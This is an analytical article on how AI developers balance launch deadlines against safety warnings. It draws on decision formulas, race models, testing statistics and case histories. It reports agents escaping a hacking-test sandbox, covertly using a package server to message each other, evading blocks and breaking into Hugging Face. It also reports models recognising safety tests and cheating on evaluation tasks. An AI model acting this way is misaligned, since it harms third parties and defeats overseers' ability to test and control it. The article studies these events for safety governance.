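# Commercial deadlines and safety warnings in decisions to release AI systems

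## Release decisions, deadlines and safety signals

On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert during a test of an AI model's hacking skill, and the staff on call let the test continue, according to a later OpenAI technical report. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in late September the company cancelled the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how it had behaved in internal tests.

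Companies that build AI systems plan their releases well ahead and often announce them. Evidence that a system may cause harm tends to arrive after the dates are set, so the company has to decide whether the warning justifies stopping a release already under way. Space agencies, airlines and drug makers have faced this conflict between deadlines and safety for decades. AI developers have faced it only recently, and most of what outsiders know about their choices comes from the companies' own accounts or from employees who speak to journalists anonymously.

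### The stages of a model's life

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Developers first train the model to predict enormous quantities of text, then put it through reinforcement learning (RL), in which it attempts tasks and an automatic procedure strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Evaluation, the structured testing of what a model can do or tends to do, takes place during and after training. A test can itself be dangerous, because developers have to remove some protections to measure the full extent of a model's abilities. OpenAI ran ExploitGym, the hacking test of that June, without the filters that block hacking in its products, and relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to contain the consequences.

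The next stage is internal deployment, when the company's own staff start using the model for practical work, before or without any public release. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of OpenAI's policy, employees can then give a model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. This access increases the damage the model could do, even though no customer has seen the product yet.

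Developers often release a model to the public in a staged rollout, giving it first to a small share of users or tasks and widening access only if agreed measures stay within limits. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers due to follow within days, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the model's strongest hacking capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. After release, a model runs in products, increasingly as an agent that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or other software. The developer can still restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own machines, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

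A release gate is a point that a system may not pass until it meets named conditions and a named person or body approves. Developers can put one between any two stages, or inside a stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each advance. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company placed a blocking evaluation of the model's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) before internal use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes a gate within training, which would require developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

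A safety check at public release can miss models that cause harm before then. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox during hacking evaluations and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The model behind most of that activity was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it would never have reached such a check.

### Who decides

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a safety framework, a policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The final decision therefore rests with people who are also responsible for the launch schedule. In August 2026 OpenAI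 was preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the board's members, must approve a decision to go ahead if it rests partly on marginal risk (roughly, how much danger a model adds to what already exists), according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request outside review of the company's risk reports, according to Anthropic (2026). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July.

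### What counts as a safety signal

A safety signal is any observation suggesting that a system may cause harm. It need not be proof, and the people who receive it can rarely tell immediately how serious it is.

A failed evaluation is the easiest safety signal to recognise, because the developer has usually decided in advance what result would be bad. In a test of dangerous abilities, the bad result is a high score. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that after internal evaluations of GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

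Monitoring alerts come from software that tracks a system while it runs. On 19 July, monitoring software at OpenAI detected unusual activity in the accounts and permissions of an internal server. The company investigated and found within a day that its agents had taken part in the Hugging Face break-in.

Other signals begin with a person, such as a tester who finds a system's behaviour odd but has no failed test to point to. In late May an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a server for software packages as a message board for other agents, which nobody had designed it to do. Engineers call this an anomaly, meaning behaviour that the design or the expected results do not explain, whether or not it has done harm.

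Employees also e-mail their concerns to managers. Outsiders rarely see these e-mails, but they can sometimes read a company's rules for raising concerns. In February 2026 Anthropic expanded the channels its staff can use to report breaches of its safety policy, and added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

Finally, outside researchers, customers or injured parties may report what they have found. Hugging Face published an account of the intrusion into its systems on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 had already listed regulators and the press among the ways the company might learn of a safety incident, along with monitoring, its own employees and users.

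### Where the dates come from

Most reasons for choosing a release date are unrelated to the model's condition, and the one developers mention most readily is competition. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models despite the competitive disadvantage, and without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI was arguing for common industry rules at the time, so it had a reason to stress the point. Still, any developer that pauses without knowing what its competitors are doing risks falling behind them.

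Investors also create deadlines. A company about to raise money has an interest in showing a strong new product before investors settle on a price. When OpenAI paused some work in August 2026 and Anthropic did not, Axios observed in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that the two might end up on different release timelines while both prepared to go public.

Developer conferences set a date and an audience months ahead, but companies do not always release a model in time for them. News that GPT-6.1 Astra would not be released came a day before OpenAI's annual conference, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Deadlines in customer contracts can be harder to move. If a supplier has promised a feature by a certain day, and only the new model can provide it, a delay may lead to penalties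 or the loss of the customer.

Large training runs need many specialised chips, which companies reserve in advance and pay for whether or not they use them. During a pause, some of that capacity sits idle or engineers have to find other work for it. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company stopped reinforcement learning training on its latest models intended for release for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tested safeguards on smaller runs.

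Some release dates are only announcements, which a company can withdraw. OpenAI expected to release a downloadable model in early summer 2025, then rescheduled it. A week before the new date, the company postponed the release indefinitely to run more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that nobody could take the model back once it was out, The Hans India reported in *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*.

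People who have worked towards a date for months also become attached to it. They are reluctant to drop a plan after spending time and money on it, and they don't want to look half-hearted in front of the team. The American space industry has called this "go fever" since the Apollo 1 fire of 1967. Pilots use the term "plan continuation error" when a crew continues towards its destination even though conditions have become unfavourable. In a November 2026 lawsuit, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges a similar problem at OpenAI, where he says the internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI can contest this claim in court.

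### Five steps from signal to action

A safety signal can change something only if people notice it, interpret it, report it, decide what to do about it and act on that decision. If they fail at any step, the warning is lost. If staff handled each step correctly 90% of the time and the steps were independent, only about 59% of signals would lead to the right action (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The 90% figure is illustrative, and real steps are not independent, since a badly interpreted signal is unlikely to reach anyone senior.

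The Hugging Face incident involved problems at most of these points. The agents compromised the platform's systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI failed to notice until a week later (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI has since added more monitoring of its agents.

OpenAI was also slow to interpret the signals. On 17 July, after learning of Hugging Face's disclosure, it contacted the platform as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data had been affected. When the 19 July alert came in, OpenAI's staff at first saw no connection between the two events. The link became clear the next day, after responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation.

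Reporting a safety signal means getting it to someone with the authority to stop the work, who is often not the person who understands the signal. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realize in early July that the agents' message board existed or why it mattered, although others in the company had seen it in use in May.

When a safety signal arrives, the decision depends partly on whether those who want to proceed must show that the system is safe or those who want to stop must show that it is dangerous. The same evidence can lead to opposite decisions under the two rules. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it has treated models as over a danger threshold when it could not rule out that they had crossed it, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed.

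The last step can fail even when the other four go reasonably well. On 5 July responders at OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control of the package server. They took it offline the same day, stopped new work from using the shared login the agents had used, blocked the vulnerable routes and warned the software's maker. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July. The agents kept looking for other routes, and from 8 July they were using a different, previously unknown flaw in the same software to reach the internet.

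### Hindsight and the missing cases

The early signs were less obvious at the time than they look when listed in order. Readers of an incident report know how the incident ended and which alerts were part of it, but the staff on call in June did not. People who know an outcome overestimate how foreseeable it was, an error psychologists call hindsight bias. The alert of 27 June was for a port sweep, a scan of a network for ways in. Such a scan could easily have an innocent explanation during a test that has models find and exploit security weaknesses.

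OpenAI concedes that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The qualification about hindsight is fair, but it is also convenient for the company, whose staff made the decision. To judge such a decision properly, one would want to know what information the staff had, what else the observation could have meant, how disruptive a halt would have been, and how many similar alerts had been false alarms. Accounts of accidents tend to omit that last number, but without it nobody can say whether stopping for every such alert would have been prudent or would have brought testing to a standstill.

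The surviving record is also skewed toward cases that ended in accidents. After an accident, investigators collect e-mails and interview witnesses, whereas a heeded warning may lead only to a changed date, which companies often don't explain. The Free Press Journal called the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra a rare case of a major developer holding back a model on safety grounds. It is rare among publicly known cases, but developers may have held back other models without saying so. They do have a motive to disclose restraint when it reflects well on them. In November, OpenAI cited the withheld model as evidence that it was pacing its releases.

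Records of warnings that people overrode without causing harm are the scarcest, because neither the company nor an investigator has much reason to write them up. A collection of disasters can therefore show how organisations lose warnings, but not how often lost warnings lead to disaster. Heeded warnings do not show this either. For example, OpenAI withheld this version of GPT-6.1 Astra from its customers, so nobody can observe what it would have done if they had used it.

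## Weighing the cost of a delay against a warning

Delaying a release makes sense when the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs what it costs. In symbols, a developer should delay if

p × d × L > C

where p is the probability that the system has a serious defect, d is the chance that the delay lets the developer find and fix it, L is the loss if the system ships with the defect, and C is the cost of the delay. People who want more time usually argue about p and L. They also need an answer on d, because two extra weeks with no plan for using them prevent nothing.

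A warning changes p. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, is easiest to apply to odds:

odds of a defect after the warning = odds before × (chance of such a warning if the defect exists ÷ chance of it if there is no defect)

The ratio in brackets measures the warning's strength as evidence. If a tester files a certain kind of report before half of all defective releases and one in twenty sound ones, the ratio is ten. If the tester files the same report before every release, the ratio is one and p does not change. Without a count of earlier false alarms, staff have to guess the ratio.

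### An invented example

In an invented example, a product has a 2% chance of a serious defect that would cause $500m of losses. A delay would cost $20m and would certainly expose and fix any such defect. The delay would prevent an average of $10m of losses, less than it costs, so the developer should ship. Then a report arrives that is ten times likelier if the defect exists. The odds of a defect rise from 2:98 to 20:98, a probability of about 17%. The delay would now prevent an average of about $85m of losses, so the developer should hold the release.

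| Situation | p | d | Loss counted | Expected loss prevented | Decision if delay costs $20m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 2% | 1 | $500m | $10m | Ship |
| Report received | 17% | 1 | $500m | $85m | Hold |
| Report received, company bears a fifth of the loss | 17% | 1 | $100m | $17m | Ship |
| Report received, delay has an even chance of curing the defect | 17% | 0.5 | $500m | $42m | Hold |

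A company that bears only a fifth of the loss releases the system despite the report, even if its staff read the evidence correctly. If the full loss is counted and d is 1, a delay is worthwhile once p exceeds 4%, and a report slightly more than twice as likely with a defect as without one would be enough to justify it. For the company that bears a fifth of the loss, the threshold is 20%, so the report would have to be more than twelve times as likely with a defect as without one.

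The formula is hard to apply to very large losses. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If a disaster would cost $200bn, a $20m delay would pay for itself by removing a one-in-10,000 chance of it. Developers can hardly measure a probability that small in a new system, so their decision depends heavily on which side has the burden of proof.

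### Why the inputs favour shipping

A company knows when a delay will cost it money, and its finance department can often estimate how much from the lost sales, idle chips and contract penalties. The loss from a defect is uncertain, may never happen, and often falls on someone else. When OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026, they broke into another company, Hugging Face.

Anthropic raised $81.3bn when it went public in November 2026, and its employees hold equity worth an estimated $232bn, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first* (2026). Legal experts told NPR that the demands of being a public company may cloud safety decisions that could hurt the share price, such as delaying a risky model. A disaster would also hurt the share price, which gives shareholders some reason to want caution. But a missed launch would hurt them within days, while a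 disaster might never happen.

Past spending also distorts the estimate of C. That money is gone whether or not the product ships, so it shouldn't count, but people find it hard to ignore. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked participants to imagine running an aviation company that was developing a plane invisible to radar, just as a competitor began selling a better one. When the company had already spent $10m and the project was 90% complete, 41 of 48 participants chose to finish it. When the company had spent nothing on the plane and an employee proposed using its last $1m of research funds to develop one, only 10 of 60 agreed.

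Personal responsibility makes it even harder to change course, a pattern psychologists call escalation of commitment. For *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw had 240 business students play an executive allocating research money between two divisions of a company. Some chose which division received the first $10m, while others were told that a predecessor had chosen. They then saw how the division had performed and decided how much of a further $20m to give it. When the division had done badly, students who had chosen it themselves gave it about $13m on average, compared with about $9m from students whose predecessor had chosen it.

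These were role-plays with no real money at stake, so the size of the effect inside a company is unknown. But they suggest that the executive who announced a launch date is poorly placed to judge whether to abandon it. Withdrawing an announcement does real harm, such as disappointing customers, and that harm belongs in C. The executive also feels embarrassed at having been wrong, but that is a poor reason to expose other people to a defect.

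### How competition raises the cost of waiting

Much of C depends on what competitors do during the delay. In November 2026 Anthropic put off training its next frontier model until January. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* (Mathur) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay, so the case is a better example of what a company may lose by waiting than of how it responds to a warning.

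*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how a close race affects safety, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution reduces a team's chance of finishing first. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" toward other teams. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

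Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival's project is worth s × e to it. The cut also makes disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, at an expected cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

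s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

Adding teams lowers the safety level s. A team in a crowded race will probably lose anyway, so it expects to suffer less from its own recklessness, while the gain from reducing safety stays the same. Greater enmity between teams also lowers s. A higher μ raises s because capability then counts for more in the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

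Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions, and it sometimes wins because the other teams are even weaker. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to cut precautions to stay ahead unless it leads the runner-up by at least e. In the model, risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, but the other results have exceptions. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when μ and e are both low. If teams know only their own capability and μ is high, adding teams reduces the risk, because a weak team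 is then less likely to come first.

Armstrong and colleagues mention that real teams would have only fuzzy information about capabilities, that enmity would vary between teams, and that their model goes straight to the equilibrium without following the steps that lead there. Other simplifications matter more for release decisions. The model has a single race with one winner, whereas AI companies release new systems every few months and share a market. Its teams know exactly how much risk each cut in safety adds, so they could learn nothing new about risk from a warning. Every team also loses everything in a disaster, whereas a real developer may bear only part of the loss, which would make it less careful than the model predicts.

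A later paper, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), relaxes some of these assumptions. In its model, two players choose between safe and unsafe development over many rounds, and an unsafe player may be found out and earn nothing. Exposure gives customers and regulators some influence over the race.

People playing a similar game respond strongly to their opponents. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the unsafe option gave a higher immediate payoff and faster progress, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback. Participants were more likely to choose it if their opponent had chosen it in the previous round. Those who were ahead tended to make fewer unsafe choices, while falling behind kept up the incentive to take risks. These factors mattered more than the maximum risk or the participants'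 general appetite for risk. But the setback fell only on the player who took the risk, so the experiment does not test how people behave when others would bear the setback.

### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

A careless rival can also lower a developer's estimate of L, because releasing a dangerous capability adds less harm if another company already offers it without safeguards. OpenAI used this reasoning in its April 2025 framework, arguing that if a rival releases a system with high-risk capabilities and no comparable safeguards, the overall danger rises and OpenAI's own safeguards can do less to reduce it.

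The framework therefore allows OpenAI to lower its requirements in that area of capability. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when the framework appeared. The conditions keep OpenAI's safeguards above the rival's, but that minimum falls whenever the rival's safeguards get weaker. OpenAI plans to revise the framework and may change this wording.

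Anthropic's May 2025 policy contained a broader promise, which the company described as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks below acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that approach. In the current version, 3.4, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

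GovAI describes another reason for Anthropic to change its policy. The old policy's strict rules gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher danger threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

Anthropic still lists protections that it expects to achieve whatever its competitors do, but its promises to delay depend on where competitors stand. If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make such an argument and its own protections fall short of theirs.

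Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause. It clarified in an April 2026 revision that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but the revision does not require it to.

The two companies' policies also treat uncertainty about rivals differently. OpenAI's requirements stay in place until it has confirmed that a rival has released a dangerous system. Anthropic's promises to delay take effect only once it has good evidence about its rivals, so it can continue while it is uncertain.

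The meaning of "highly capable" is another difficulty. Anthropic ties the term to a threshold, which it meets if its models could replace its entire research staff or if AI-driven research is likely to double the pace of progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article with a bot listed as co-author, the company said in a stock market filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold on its own, though it called that assessment uncertain.

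METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had reviewed Anthropic's internal data that autumn. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group* reported METR's conclusion that the company's public risk report from August understated how much development was accelerating. Zinner writes that METR used the private version of the report to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of doubling. That figure is so close to the threshold that the company's judgement can decide whether it applies. Even if it does, the promise to delay requires evidence of a clear lead, which will be hard to find if American competitors are only months behind.

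### The case for releasing sooner

If L covers harm to people outside the company, C should also cover the benefits those people lose while they wait for the system. Suppose users in the invented example would lose $30m worth of benefits during the delay, raising its total cost to $50m. A delay with an even chance of curing the defect would prevent about $42m of expected losses, so the developer should now ship, even after receiving the report.

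In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects AI to bring enormous gains in medicine, science and poverty reduction, and considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He runs a company that sells AI, and most of these gains lie in the future. They are a stronger argument against a halt than against a delay of a few weeks, because people waiting for a new model can usually keep using the old one and lose only the improvement.

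Early release can also reveal defects that further testing would miss. OpenAI treats any single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. If more testing is unlikely to expose a fault, d is small and waiting achieves little. A limited release may then be better than a full launch or a delay. In the invented example, releasing to 5% of users might put only $25m at risk, and the expected loss would be about $4m at the higher probability.

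Releasing a system to a small group first limits the harm only if the harm grows with the number of users and the developer can detect problems and withdraw the system. A chatbot that gives bad tax advice may meet these conditions. An agent that can break into other companies' computers may not, because a single copy could cause most of the damage. A downloadable model doesn't meet them either, because the developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

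The argument about less careful rivals is harder to assess. Amodei believes that a responsible company can start a "Race to the Top", in which other developers copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. As evidence, he says he asked recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them, and that those companies then took more interest in the practice. He admits that leading the field strengthens this influence but also accelerates AI development. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's progress encourages others to race as well, and that by Amodei's own account a company can influence its rivals from second place. Any developer can also regard itself as the careful one, so the argument could lead all of them to release without waiting.

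Even if the argument is right, it justifies only limited haste. Mathur reports that Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months in general. If every American company stopped for six weeks while Chinese developers kept working at full speed, the delay would use up about a tenth to a quarter of that lead.

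## Pre-release testing under a fixed launch date

A fixed launch date can leave testers with time for fewer tests, so they miss more faults, and the people who approve the launch may give too little weight to the faults that testers do find. Both problems appear in the history of GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT. OpenAI compressed some of its safety tests into one week before the May 2024 launch, and in April 2025 it shipped an update despite its own testers' doubts. OpenAI did not mention a deadline in its account of the April decision.

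### The chance of missing a fault

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of its runs, and testers carry out n independent runs. Each run goes well with probability 1 − p, so all of them go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs has a 9.5% chance of appearing in 1,000 tests. Testers need about 30,000 runs to raise that chance to 95%. If they see no failures in n runs, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

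After release, users will run the model far more often than the testers did. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in the spring of 2025. If each of them held one conversation a week, a fault that affects one conversation in 10,000 would occur 50,000 times a week.

Suppose a team can complete 1,000 runs per working day. If a deadline cuts testing from 20 working days to five, the team's chance of seeing the one-in-10,000 fault falls from 86% to 39%. After a short or a long test, the team could truthfully tell the launch committee that it had found no failures, but the short test would be weaker evidence that the product is safe. The invented product in the previous section began with a 2% chance of a serious defect. If that defect appears once in 10,000 runs, 1,000 clean tests reduce the 2% only to 1.8%, whereas 30,000 reduce it to 0.1%.

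Testers can improve their odds of finding rare failures by looking for them deliberately, which the industry calls red teaming. A skilled red teamer may provoke in an afternoon a failure that ordinary users would meet once in a million conversations. But the developer cannot tell from the result how often ordinary users will meet it.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to estimate that frequency without running millions of tests. They measured the probability that each test query would produce a given bad behaviour. They showed that the highest probability in a batch rises predictably as the batch gets bigger, so a developer can extrapolate from a small batch to a much larger one. Their forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, for behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis. Someone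 must still decide beforehand which behaviour to measure. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes several newer techniques for the same problem, and cautions that direct tests, even those that imitate real conversations, have limited statistical resolution for sufficiently rare behaviour.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that a test resembles real use and that testers recognise a fault when they see one. If they recognise it only half the time, they need twice as many runs. If nobody is looking for that kind of fault, extra runs may not help at all.

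Some faults cannot appear in a short test. A chatbot may refuse a dangerous request at first and then comply as the user rephrases it over a long conversation. Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests can miss this behaviour, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Agents are even harder to test, because one run may take hours and testers do not have time for thousands of them. METR (2026) used five tasks to test the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. A handful of difficult tasks can give a fair idea of a model's capabilities, but a search for rare misbehaviour would need many more runs.

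A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. The fault then occurs less often in testing than in use, and more tests only measure the lower rate more precisely. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could often tell an evaluation from real use even when it did not mention this in its output. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the company that this was not yet distorting the results much. According to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026), the research group Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could recognise evaluations too.

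Researchers disagree about how much this undermines testing. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes an open statement by Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, that the field was losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that there was fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal. Both can be right, since evidence about today's models may not apply to models that recognise tests more reliably.

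Testers may also be unable to agree on what a result means. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a very large margin of error, if it discarded those attempts. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. A longer test of the same kind would not have settled how to count the cheating. METR concluded from other evidence, including benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

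### The GPT-4o launch of May 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post cited three people, unnamed because they feared retaliation, who said that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company invited staff to a launch party at one of its San Francisco offices before testing began. Testers then completed the work in a single week, despite complaints from employees. One of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process."

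OpenAI disputed the conclusion more than the facts. A representative of its preparedness team, which ran the tests, also speaking anonymously, confirmed that they took place in one week. He conceded that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. His team had rehearsed beforehand and had human evaluators in several cities ready to start as soon as the model arrived, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She added that OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

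The one week also covered only part of the testing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, more than 100 outside red teamers worked on versions of the model from early March until late June. They had been looking for problems for about ten weeks by the launch and continued for more than a month afterwards. OpenAI published the card on 8 August 2024, almost three months after the public began using the model.

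In April the representative had seen that time would be short and had agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The plan was sensible because a bad result would not force the company to choose between safety and its launch date, but it depended on the tests detecting any problem in time. The preparedness team had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results, and a subtle warning sign might have needed more.

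Many employees had expected the model to pass, and nothing in the Post's account suggests that the compressed tests missed a catastrophic danger. The employees' complaint was that the company treated the tests as an afterthought. The party invitations are weaker evidence than they may seem, since any company planning a launch has to book things in advance. But testers could see from the invitations which result their colleagues expected, and the invitations made a postponement more embarrassing. The representative recalled his team saying, "Let's not do it again," and Held said the company had committed to allowing more time in future.

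### The shortened tests of 2025

Less than a year later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it spent on testing. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the report was based on accounts from eight people familiar with the matter. They said that staff and outside groups had recently been given only days to evaluate the company's models. Testers of GPT-4, which was released in March 2023, had six months. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* identified the soon-to-be-released o3 as one of the models given less testing time.

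According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*, one of the newspaper's sources said that testers had discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. A test lasting a few days would presumably have missed them. How far that applies to later models depends on why the discovery took two months. If the testers needed to run more tests, automation could now run them much faster. If they needed time to learn how to draw the capabilities out, they could reuse some of that knowledge on the next model but would have to learn again whenever a model could do something new.

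OpenAI replied that it still gave priority to safety, and pointed to automated tools and to tests on nearly finished versions of its models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Automation is a reasonable answer to part of the criticism, because the formula depends on the number of runs, not the number of days. Testing a nearly finished version lets testers start earlier, but it is riskier because further training can change the model's behaviour. The developer has to show that the earlier results still apply to the version it releases.

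The change was also less uniform than the press accounts suggest, because OpenAI evidently gave different groups different amounts of time. According to OpenAI's documents, METR worked on o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, for 15 days. That is far less than six months, but more than the few days that other testers described to the Financial Times.

### How long outside evaluators get

Developers rarely publish full timetables of their internal tests, so the periods they grant to outside evaluators are the best available measure of time pressure. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the newsletter writer miclchen, lists the periods that system cards and evaluators had stated up to April 2026. The list was compiled with the help of an AI model and then spot-checked, so individual entries may contain errors. METR and NPR supply later figures.

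| Model and release date | Evaluator | Time for the evaluation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days | miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | miclchen |
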